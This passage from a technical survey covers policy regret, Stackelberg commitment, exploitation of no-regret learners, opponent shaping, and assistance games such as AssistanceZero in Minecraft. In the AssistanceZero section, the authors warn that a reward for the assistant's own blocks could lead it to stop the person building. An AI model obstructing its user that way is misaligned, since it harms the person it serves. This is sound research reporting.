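| Unlimited | Any | Proportional to T in the worst case |

Where a partner falls on this scale depends on how we describe the game. If each episode is a single round, tit-for-tat has memory because it reacts to the learner's previous policy. If an episode is a whole match and the state records the learner's last move, tit-for-tat is a fixed policy with no memory, as in the earlier MDP.

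The result for unlimited memory relies on a partner that can penalise the learner in every later episode for what it did in the first. In the breakfast example, suppose the person is at least as likely to start with milk as with lemon. If the person starts with milk, the assistant brews coffee with probability 0.4 every morning from then on, so milk and lemon both earn 1.2 on average. If the person starts with lemon, the assistant always makes tea, and lemon earns 2. The person therefore has at least a one-half chance of being stuck at 1.2 a morning when always putting out lemon would have earned 2, so policy regret grows by at least 0.4 a morning on average. External regret is zero for a person stuck at 1.2, because no choice would have earned more against the assistant's actual behaviour.

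If a person is more likely to start with lemon, the assistant can penalise lemon instead. Nguyen-Tang and Arora use the same approach in their proof for any learner. They take the policy the learner is most likely to use in the first episode and construct a partner that penalises it forever. The theorem therefore shows that every learner fails against some partner, which may be different for each learner.

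A partner with no memory can still be hard to learn against if its policy keeps changing. Because the partner doesn't react to the learner, external and policy regret are the same. The lower bound on regret comes from a problem in which each episode takes place in one of L MDPs, chosen at random and hidden from the learner. Each MDP has S states and A actions, and the learner has to find a policy that does well on average across them. With two actions and S = L = 20, the factor (SA/L)^L in the bound is about a million. Ignoring constants, the learner would need about 100 million episodes to bring its average regret per episode down to 0.1.

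A fixed response rule doesn't solve the problem if the rule is arbitrary. Suppose the partner responds the same way to every learner policy except one, and the learner earns a reward only with that one. Trying other policies gives no hint about which one works, as with a combination lock. In a game with 5 states, 10 steps and 2 actions, the learner has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a quadrillion.

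Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition they call consistency. If two of the learner's policies choose the same action in a given state at a given step, the partner must respond to both in the same way there. In the game just described, the learner then has only 100 responses to estimate, one for each combination of step, state and action. For a partner with memory 1, their algorithm repeats the following steps:

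1. It estimates the game's transitions from past episodes and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
2. For each step, state and action, it keeps every response distribution that fits the partner's observed moves nearly as well as the best-fitting one.
3. It calculates the highest value that each of its policies could have under these estimates, and plays the policy with the highest value for one episode.

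This reduces policy regret to order √T. However, the third step compares every policy in an enormous set, so the method uses data efficiently but not computing time.

A partner that plans ahead may not be consistent, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested partner has reason to be. In the coffee-tin game, whether the assistant should go to the shop when the tin is empty depends on whether the person will brew when it is full. If the person stops brewing from a full tin, a sensible assistant stops shopping, even though the person's behaviour when the tin is empty has not changed. Consistency rules out this response. The theorem allows slight violations of consistency, but they add regret proportional to T.

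### Giving the partner time to react

When the partner remembers the learner's last m policies, the learner can't judge a new one by its first result, because the partner is still reacting to the old ones. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's second algorithm therefore plays each new policy for m − 1 episodes before it starts collecting data. It also switches policies rarely and gradually eliminates those that look worse. Its regret is again of order √T, but the bound gets worse if some situations come up very rarely.

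Arora, Dekel and Tewari had used a simpler version of this idea in 2012. Their learner repeats one action for a whole batch of rounds and then passes the average result to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which treats the batch as a single round. Against tit-for-tat, batches of 10 rounds give these averages:

| Move in the previous batch | Average if the learner now cooperates | Average if the learner now defects |
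|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Defected | 2.7 | 1.0 |

With batches of four rounds or more, cooperation looks better than defection whatever the learner did before. This corrects the mistake of the earlier learner, which recorded no state and learned to defect.

Holding actions fixed slows learning because the learner gets fewer separate results to learn from. With the best batch size, the policy regret for a learner choosing among a fixed set of actions grows as T^(2/3). After a million rounds, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T (again ignoring constants). The batch method works against any partner with limited memory, even if the partner's response rule changes over time.

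These guarantees compare the learner only with a single policy or action used throughout. A stricter measure, *complete policy regret*, compares it with the best sequence of actions. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) shows that no learner can efficiently keep this regret low in every case, even if the partner has limited memory and a fixed response rule.

### Memory that fades

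A limit on memory may also restrict the partner less than it seems. Consider a partner that remembers only the previous round, cooperating if both players cooperated in it and defecting otherwise. This partner behaves exactly like grim trigger, because once the learner defects, the partner defects in the next round and each of its defections causes another. Liu and colleagues prove that players who pass information forward through their own actions can make low regret impossible even with a memory of one round. Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem because the memory in their model covers only the learner's policies, not the partner's own moves.

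Liu and colleagues instead assume that the partner's memory fades. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the partner's probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ here measures memory and is not the discount factor. Their measure, Repeated Policy Regret, also allows stronger comparison policies, which can respond to the history of play, as tit-for-tat does, and can change slowly over time. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret.

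However, the efficient methods need strong assumptions. One minimises a simplified form of this regret that covers only policy changes made in one round at a time. Its theorem requires γ to be at most 1/8 when there are two players. A partner that defects 20% of the time after one history can then defect at most about 23% of the time after any other, which rules out anything close to tit-for-tat. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but each can safely catch a hare alone, the methods of Liu and colleagues can lead to more cooperative play and higher payoffs.

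*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T result to learners that can't observe the full state. It replaces the requirement of exact consistency with smoothness, which means that a small change in the partner's forecast of the learner's next action can cause only a small change in the partner's response. The learner keeps each policy for many episodes but abandons it early if the data contradict the model behind it. The bound also holds for partners whose memory fades geometrically. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general, even against a partner with a fixed policy.

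### Commitment and Stackelberg equilibrium

Policy regret is closely related to an older idea from economics, the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower who knows it plays a best response. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn through its choice of commitment, given how the follower will respond. If the partner has memory 1 and always best-responds to the learner's current policy, the benchmark in policy regret equals the learner's Stackelberg value as leader.

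At breakfast, a person who always puts out milk will get coffee from a best-responding assistant and earn 3. Suppose instead that the two have settled on lemon with tea. The person's external regret is zero, since lemon is the best response to tea. But their policy regret grows by 1 every morning, because always putting out milk would have led the assistant to switch to coffee.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, note that the leader's Stackelberg value is never lower than its payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher. Commitment doesn't help in matching pennies, because the follower can exploit any preference for heads or tails.

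### Exploiting a no-regret learner

The partner can also be the leader. If it repeats its Stackelberg policy, a no-regret learner faces a fixed partner and learns to play a best response. Deng and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the game, the partner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value this way. They also show that the partner can sometimes earn much more by changing its play at the right moment.

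In the example, the partner chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the partner's payoff first, and we use 0.1 for a payoff that is a small variable in the original example.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner's Stackelberg value is 0. The partner would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and the partner loses 2.

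Suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total payoff so far, and the partner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the learner is playing Left. After 50 rounds of Bottom, Left has lost its lead. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, because Middle's losses in the first half keep its total below Right's. The partner earns 2 in each of these rounds, for a total of 900.

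The learner's total is 0. No single column would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds, so the learner's external regret is also 0. But Middle was the better reply in all 450 rounds when the learner played Right. Standard no-regret methods such as multiplicative weights shift more gradually, but the partner exploits them in the same way. Deng and colleagues prove that the partner's strategy works against every *mean-based* algorithm, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's.

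Sellers can use a similar strategy on a buyer whose bidding algorithm learns this way. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) describes how an auctioneer can start with low prices, which reward aggressive bidding, and raise them once the buyer has learned to bid high. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example of such a pricing game in which the seller can take the buyer's entire gain from trade. But *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points to other games in which both sides benefit when the learner uses an exploitable algorithm.

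A partner facing a Q-learner can steer the learner's value estimates. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) treats these estimates as the state of a decision problem, in which the Q-learning rule determines how the state changes. A single partner that knows the rule therefore faces an MDP, with the learner as its fixed partner. Because the estimates are continuous, the paper approximates them on a grid to make the problem solvable.

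### How a learner can protect itself

The learner in the 1,000-round example would have detected its mistake if it had tracked its results for each action separately. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing the learner's total with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, such as Middle for Right. Each action can have a different replacement. The learner's swap regret in the example is 450.

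Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's average swap regret goes to zero, the partner's average payoff can't stay above its Stackelberg value. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be nearly a best response to the partner's average play, or the learner would have swap regret. So by committing to that average play, the partner could have earned about as much as it did in that group. No commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value, so the partner can't average much more than that in any group.

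In some games, low external regret is enough to protect the learner. When the learner has only two actions, as at breakfast, low external regret implies low swap regret. When the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, low external regret holds the partner to its Stackelberg value. In other games, the learner needs low swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that every no-regret algorithm that a partner can't exploit in this way also has no swap regret. Hartline adds that games with private information, or with several moves in sequence, require still stronger conditions.

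The partner may not know enough to exploit the learner, or even to lead it. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a partner can't in general learn to steer a learner to the Stackelberg equilibrium if it knows only that the learner has no regret, though it can if it knows more about the learner's algorithm. Protection against exploitation can also make a learner easier to lead. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which a partner needs exponentially many rounds, in the number of actions, to find its Stackelberg policy against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against any learner with no swap regret.

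When several learners face the same partner, protecting each one individually is not enough. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without sharing random numbers, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no polynomial-time method can combine this joint protection with low external regret in all games, unless every problem in the class PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm.

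### Agents that anticipate their partner's learning

Some algorithms are designed to influence how their partner learns, a technique called opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two examples. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018) uses a model of the opponent to take into account how the agent's own actions will change the opponent's next update. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) learns to do this without such a model.

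Shaping can be a form of exploitation. In the 2025 paper *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, shapers earned an average of 0.98 per round in repeated matching pennies, winning almost every round. Their opponents' learning therefore did not achieve even low external regret, which would have kept the shapers' average payoff near its equilibrium value.

When each side can exploit the other, they may end up cooperating instead. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks on 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against simple partners with randomly chosen fixed rules. It didn't know which kind it was facing, so it had to infer this from the moves and adapt during the match. The networks learned to cooperate with each other.

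Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages, starting with a network trained only against the simple partners, which learned to find a best response during a match. When they froze this network and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort it. Because the first network adapted to its partner's play, the second could push it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within matches and then across training.

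The networks settled on mutual defection if they knew from the start whom they were facing, or if they trained only against other learning networks. In both cases they did not need to learn to adapt during a match, so neither could shape how the other adapted. The experiments cover one game and small networks, but they suggest that the adaptability that makes a learner exploitable can also help two learners avoid mutual defection.

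## A person learning alongside a fixed assistant and a learning one

A person and an assistant built to serve them share a goal, so neither gains by exploiting the other. Even when the person knows exactly what they want, the two can still do badly if the person never learns to use the assistant well or if they settle into a poor routine together.

### The argument from convergence

A person facing a robot with a stationary policy is in an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). According to the forum post discussed at the start, the person will therefore find an optimal policy in time, because standard learning methods provably converge. But useful assistants usually remember things. An assistant that has seen lemon on the table all week may make tea more often. It can still count as fixed if it always updates its beliefs and acts on them in the same way. The state of the person's MDP then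 has to include those beliefs, which the person can't see. A person who ignores them is like the learner that kept no record of its own moves against tit-for-tat and learned to defect.

The claim that the person will solve the problem is harder to defend. The Q-learning theorem covers a learner that keeps trying every action in every situation and averages the results in a particular way. Suppose an assistant accepts 20 commands and the person uses it in 50 situations. Trying each command ten times in each situation takes 10,000 uses, or 500 days at 20 uses a day, even if all the situations come up equally often. A person who stops experimenting once something works will never gather this evidence, and the developer may change the assistant before someone who keeps experimenting can finish.

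People can also do things that Q-learning can't, such as read instructions, ask other users or work out what a command probably does. With a simple assistant, they may find the best policy in an afternoon. But they would succeed because of what they already know, not because of the convergence theorem.

### Why the reply puts most of the problem here

The reply to the post rejects the claim that people will find an optimal policy. It adds that the cooperation part seems fairly easy if standard inverse reinforcement learning already works for inferring goals.

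If everyone converged to an optimal policy, this method could correctly treat their behaviour as optimal, and an assistant could learn a lot about people's goals by watching them. It could not learn everything because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many reward functions generally fit the same behaviour. But the hardest part of inferring people's goals from their behaviour is telling their mistakes from their preferences, and an argument that assumes optimal behaviour leaves out the mistakes.

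The reply links to two posts about such mistakes. In one, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe how a wrong model of a person leads to wrong conclusions about their values. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a model may infer that they like resetting them. Forgetting also matters for the convergence argument, because a Q-learning table keeps every estimate until new evidence changes it.

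Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it gives her a reward of −1, and finishing it gives her a reward of R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. An optimal agent would do the task on the first day if R is large enough to be worth the effort, and otherwise never, but Alice does it on the last day.

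Steinhardt and Evans ran inverse reinforcement learning on Alice's choices. After six days, a model that assumed optimal behaviour with some random noise assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that Alice didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned to about where it had started. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. This model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

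This kind of discounting can make Alice put the task off until the last day. Suppose that anything d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value, and that the task takes effort worth −1 to her on the day she does it and brings a reward of 2.5 the day after. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. The comparison is the same every day before the last, so she keeps waiting. On the last day her only alternative is never to do the task, which is worth 0, so she does it.

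The convergence theorem assumes a constant discount factor, under which a plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow. But Alice's optimal policy depends on the day we evaluate it, so it is unclear what she would converge to.

The other post is by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that more data would not solve the problem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he thinks finding a reasonable account of what the person wants would be a wide-open problem, because people are not rational agents with some noise added.

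To separate a person's values from their mistakes, an assistant needs a model of the mistakes, and it can't choose that model by predictive accuracy. Suppose an assistant always makes coffee, but one morning in ten the person puts out lemon instead of milk. They may enjoy a change, in which case the assistant should make tea now and then, or they may be half asleep, in which case it should move the milk to the front of the fridge. Both explanations predict lemon on 10% of mornings. Christiano adds that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour would let a machine imitate people but not improve on their decisions.

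He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The forum argument is likely to hold best in the same narrow tasks, where people get quick feedback and many chances to practise. The two posts give good reasons to doubt that people generally reach an optimal policy, even after long experience with one assistant, but neither measures how far short they fall.

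### Settling for 5 when 10 is possible

But suppose the person learns perfectly. The person and the assistant each choose A or B. Each receives 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The assistant always chooses B.

The person's estimates converge to 0 for A and 5 for B, so they choose B from then on. This is a best response, and it meets the theorem's guarantees. Their external regret stops growing, and so does their policy regret, because no choice of theirs would have changed what the assistant did. But they receive only half the reward the two could have had. The loss comes entirely from the assistant's policy, so the person can't recover it by learning more.

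An assistant that chooses B only some of the time can cause the same problem. If it chooses B with probability q, the person earns 10(1 − q) on average from A and 5q from B, so B is the better choice whenever q is above two thirds. At q = 0.7, the person's best choice is B, which earns 3.5 on average.

Having the assistant learn too may not help. Suppose both the person and the assistant have settled on B, but each picks at random on 5% of rounds to explore. Each chooses A on 2.5% of rounds. For either of them, A earns 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 on average and B earns 5 × 0.975, or about 4.9. They choose A together in only about one round in 1,600, and ordinary learners would average that round with the many in which only one of them chose A.

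A designer can address this problem by giving the assistant a better policy, which requires a good idea of what people want and how they behave. Alternatively, the person and the assistant can both learn by rules designed to find the best pair of policies.

### Computing the assistant's best response to a model of a person

One way to design a better assistant is to fix a model of the person and compute the assistant's best response to it. The assistant is then the learner and the person is the fixed partner, the reverse of their roles in the forum argument. The assistant has to infer the person's goal, so its problem is a partially observable MDP.

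*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it block by block. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's actions but not the plan. Each correct change to the building adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals.

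PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. Early in training, the assistant doesn't know the plan and places most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to place almost none. After much tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. Part of this tuning rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

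Their own method separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by simulating possible continuations from the current position. In chess, the program knows the rules and can tell who has won. Here the assistant knows neither the person's next move nor the reward, because both depend on the hidden plan. The AssistanceZero network therefore has four outputs:

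- the probability of each action the assistant might take next
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a prediction of which type of block belongs at each location
- a prediction of the person's next action

The assistant uses the last two to simulate how the person would respond and how much reward would follow. In tests with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

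The result depends on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds of model with the way real people build, using recordings of 18 building sessions with five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped.

| Model of the person | Prediction error, building alone | Share of house built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
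|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.2 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded sessions | 1.9 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The models that simply maximised reward built about three times as fast as real people at first, predicted their actions badly, and produced the least helpful assistants. This supports the reply to the forum post, since an assistant that assumed people had found the optimal policy would have been wrong even in a simple building game. Pure imitation predicted single actions well, but its small errors added up and slowed the building. A model that combined imitation with planning came closest to real people overall, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

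They then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained by imitation. The imitation assistant had learned to predict builders' actions and then to copy the expert, much as developers train a chatbot on examples of good answers. On a five-point scale, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone. Several were impressed that it removed the remaining misplaced blocks itself after they had removed one or two.

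The study provides little evidence about how people learn to work with an assistant over time, because each person worked with the AssistanceZero assistant on only one house. Laidlaw and colleagues expected participants to get faster with each attempt, so they varied the order of the conditions to keep this from distorting the comparison. The recorded sessions reflect how people behave with a human helper, and people might behave differently after longer experience with AssistanceZero.

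Once trained, the assistant is also a fixed partner. It adjusts its guesses about the plan during a session, but how it adjusts them no longer changes. A person who used it every day would again face the learning problem in the forum post, though with a much better partner than one that always chooses B.

### When both sides learn

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who both learn over T rounds. The game has N possible preferences, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Before play begins, "nature" fixes the whole sequence of preferences, one for each round. Each round then has three steps:

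1. The person sees the current preference and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the person's action, but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the preference and both actions.

Unlike in the original assistance game, the preference here can change from round to round, but the person always knows what it is. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can learn from results as well as from the person's behaviour. Only the person can tell what a different response would have earned, because they know the preference.

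Suppose the person wants coffee on half of all mornings, tea on 30% and cocoa on 20%, and can put out either a mug or a glass. The reward is 1 if the assistant makes the right drink and 0 otherwise, regardless of the vessel. Two signals can distinguish only two drinks, so the best the pair can do is use one vessel for coffee and the other for tea, which works on 80% of mornings. Either vessel can mean coffee, as long as the person and the assistant agree on which.

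They may also fail to develop any signals. If the person always puts out the mug and the assistant makes coffee whatever it sees, they succeed half the mornings, and neither can do better by changing alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that earlier theories of how signals develop allow many equilibria like this and don't guarantee that learners reach the best one.

They therefore use a stricter measure, assistance regret, which compares the pair with the best joint policy. Let h be a policy for the person, which gives an action for each preference, and let a be a policy for the assistant, which gives a response to each action. With hₜ and aₜ for the policies they use in round t and θₜ for the preference, the regret is

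AR(T) = α × max_{h, a} Σₜ r(h, a; θₜ) − Σₜ r(hₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

The factor α sets how demanding the comparison is. With α = 1, the benchmark is the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight. By this measure, the regret of the person whose assistant always chooses B grows by 5 every round, although their external regret and policy regret don't grow.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an algorithm for the person and another for the assistant that together keep assistance regret to order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and dependence on the size of the game. Both run in polynomial time. The guarantee holds for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so in the long run the pair's average reward is at least 63% of the best joint policy's.

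In the game with payoffs of 10 and 5, the guarantee is at least 6.3 per round, so the pair can't stay at B forever. But if matching on B had a payoff of 7, they could stay there and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The number of possible pairs of policies grows exponentially with the size of the game. With 10 preferences, 4 actions for the person and 5 for the assistant, there are 4¹⁰ × 5⁴ pairs, or about 655 million.

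Fixing the assistant's policy simplifies the problem because the person's best reply is then easy to find. For each preference, they take the action that leads to the best result. We therefore only need to search over the assistant's policies, each of which lists one response for every action the person might take. A policy's value for a given preference is the reward from the best entry in its list.

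This value has diminishing returns, because a new entry helps less when the list already contains good ones. Mathematicians call such functions submodular, and efficient methods exist for maximising them approximately. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapt a method that first solves an easier problem, in which the assistant can answer each signal with a mixture of responses. It then picks one response for each signal at random, using the mixture's weights as probabilities.

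The 63% comes from the random choice. Suppose the person has five signals, and the mixture for each one gives a weight of one fifth to making cocoa. In the easier problem, these weights add up to one, so cocoa counts as fully available. But if we draw the five responses independently, there is a (4/5)⁵ chance, or about 33%, that none of them is cocoa, so cocoa is available only 67% of the time. With more signals and proportionally smaller weights, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below it. The paper's method makes the draws depend on each other but has the same guarantee.

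A better factor would be possible only if a problem that researchers consider intractable had a fast solution. Suppose the assistant can prepare any of 100 breakfasts, each of which satisfies some of the person's possible cravings, and the person has ten signals. The assistant can then use at most ten breakfasts, one for each signal, and the best ten are those that together satisfy the most cravings. Choosing them is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, and in 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing a factor better than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, on this problem is NP-hard. Even if we know that either some ten breakfasts satisfy every craving or no ten satisfy much more than 63% of them, it is hard in general to tell which is true.

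A fast learning algorithm with a better factor could tell the two cases apart. We would give it random cravings and let it play until its average regret was small. It would then have a good chance of finding policies that scored well above 63% if some ten breakfasts covered everything, and no chance if no ten did. This would imply NP = RP, the same unlikely equality as in the earlier results on learning Nash equilibria.

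Like those results, this hardness result is about the worst cases in large games. In the example with two vessels and three drinks, the assistant has only nine policies, few enough to find the best one by hand.

### A steady person and a quick assistant

The person and the assistant have to find a good pair of policies and both settle on the same pair, although neither can see the other's policy. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the person runs a planning algorithm that chooses policies for both, based only on what the person wanted in earlier rounds. The person follows their half of the plan, while the assistant never sees the plan and has to learn its half from the rewards.

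The total regret then splits into parts:

assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret + δT

The planner's regret is what the pair would lose if both followed the plan exactly. The tracking regret is what they lose because the assistant has to learn its half of the plan. It compares the assistant with a benchmark that may change policy as often as the plan does, up to some limit. The last term accounts for the probability δ that the plan exceeds this limit. Setting δ = 1/T reduces that term to 1.

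This is why the person should change policy rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. While the person's policy stays the same, the assistant can learn a response as it would with any fixed partner. The phase-based rules for two learners required both sides to keep their policies fixed for long stretches, but here only the person has to.

To keep the plan stable, the planner is likely to repeat its previous choice unless the evidence has changed a lot. It also draws the random numbers for choosing responses once, before play begins, and reuses them in every round so that the plan doesn't change from one morning to the next purely by chance.

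The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the person can take. In the drinks example, one learns what to make in response to the mug, and another learns what to make in response to the glass. Each uses a method such as Fixed-Share, which always keeps some weight on every option so it can recover quickly after a change.

The rate of T^(3/4) comes from combining the two parts. The plan changes about √T times in T rounds, and the tracking regret for p separate stretches grows as √(pT). With p = √T, this gives √(√T × T) = T^(3/4). In a million rounds, the plan changes about 1,000 times, and the regret is about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum reward, ignoring other factors, which can be large. If the person and the assistant have ten actions each, the bound has an extra factor of about 100, and it guarantees nothing until they have played about 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and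 colleagues note that this dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

The person's algorithm takes no account of what the assistant does, so the person leads and the assistant follows, as in a Stackelberg game. The two therefore don't chase each other as the players in matching pennies did. When both sides share the same rewards, the best equilibrium is also the best commitment for either of them. In the game with rewards of 10 and 5, a person using this algorithm knows that matching on A would be best. They keep choosing A, receiving nothing while the assistant answers with B, until the assistant learns to answer with A. The person in the forum argument would have seen that A brought no reward and switched to B.

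The pair can learn faster if they agree on a code before play begins. Whenever the plan changes, the person plays a secret sequence of actions to alert the assistant, then spells out its new policy in code. The assistant adopts the policy at once, without experimenting. This reduces the regret to order √T, again leaving out logarithmic factors, and no pair of algorithms can do better in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the pair can reach this rate without a code.

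With two vessels, three drinks and a million mornings, the person needs 40 mornings to send the alert and 4 to send the new policy. Because the alert is so long, the chance that the person sends it by accident while asking for drinks is less than one in a million over the whole game. But the person can't ask for what they want while sending the alert and the policy, so 1,000 changes of plan would use 44,000 mornings.

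It is hard to imagine a person carrying out their half of this, since they would have to solve an optimisation problem and sample from a complicated probability distribution every morning. Like the forum argument, the theorem relies on people learning by a particular algorithm. The assistant's half is easier to put into practice, because the assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the reward, and the guarantee holds for any method with the best possible tracking regret. Such an assistant should adapt well to anyone who seldom changes their habits, whatever their reasons. It will also adapt to poor habits, so if a person always chooses B, it will learn to choose B too.

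The assistant also needs to see the true reward in every round. A rating or a click may be a poor substitute, because a person can approve of an answer that later turns out to be wrong.

### Preferences that react to play

All these guarantees assume that nature fixes the sequence of preferences before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if nature can choose each preference based on the game so far, regret can grow in proportion to T whatever the person and the assistant do.

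Their smallest case has three preferences and two signals, such as a person who wants coffee, tea or cocoa and can signal with a mug or a glass. In hindsight, the pair could always have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds, because the drink the person wanted least often came up in at most a third of them, and two signals are enough to tell the other two drinks apart.

During play, nature can hold their chance of success to one half. Suppose coffee and tea each have a better than even chance of being made when the person wants them. Then the assistant must answer one of the two signals with coffee more than half the time, and the other with tea more than half the time. Whichever signal the person sends when they want cocoa, the assistant makes cocoa less than half the time. So at least one drink always has no better than an even chance, and nature makes the person want that one.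 The regret is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round, or T/6 in total.

The proof depends on the person and the assistant making their random choices independently. If they could roll a hidden die together each morning to decide which drink to leave out, every drink would get through two thirds of the time, and nature could not limit them to one half.

The regret of T/6 is measured against the full benchmark, with α = 1. The weaker benchmark of 63% is only about 0.42 per round in this example. That is below the 0.5 that nature allows, so the proof doesn't rule out meeting it. In larger games, the proof does rule it out. With five preferences and four signals, the pair could have succeeded at least 80% of the time in hindsight, and 63% of that is about 0.506. Nature can still hold them to 0.5, so their regret grows steadily even against the weaker benchmark.

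The adversary in this proof is nature, meaning whatever determines the person's preference each morning. The person cooperates throughout and always knows what they want. A real person's preferences may also depend on what has happened before. For example, someone who has had coffee all week may want tea, and this already breaks the assumption behind the guarantees. But a loss of T/6 requires preferences that always turn to whichever drink the pair is worst at communicating, and there is no reason to expect ordinary boredom with coffee to follow that pattern.

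## Inferring what people want while they are still finding out

The assistance games described so far assume that the person knows what they want, but many people who need help don't. Someone buying their first walking boots, or living in a city with unfamiliar food, finds out what they like by trying things. Meanwhile, their choices depend on what they have tried as well as on what they like, and an assistant watching them has to tell the two apart.

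### The assumption of stable preferences

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. Both fields treat a person as someone who maximises expected reward in a Markov decision process, and both add some randomness because real choices vary. In the common Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(βR(a)), where R(a) is the option's reward and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, a person who values coffee 1 point more than tea chooses coffee 73% of the time, so an observer who sees that frequency can infer the 1-point difference.

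This approach can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But most travellers probably already know whether they mind hills, unlike people who are still finding out what they want.

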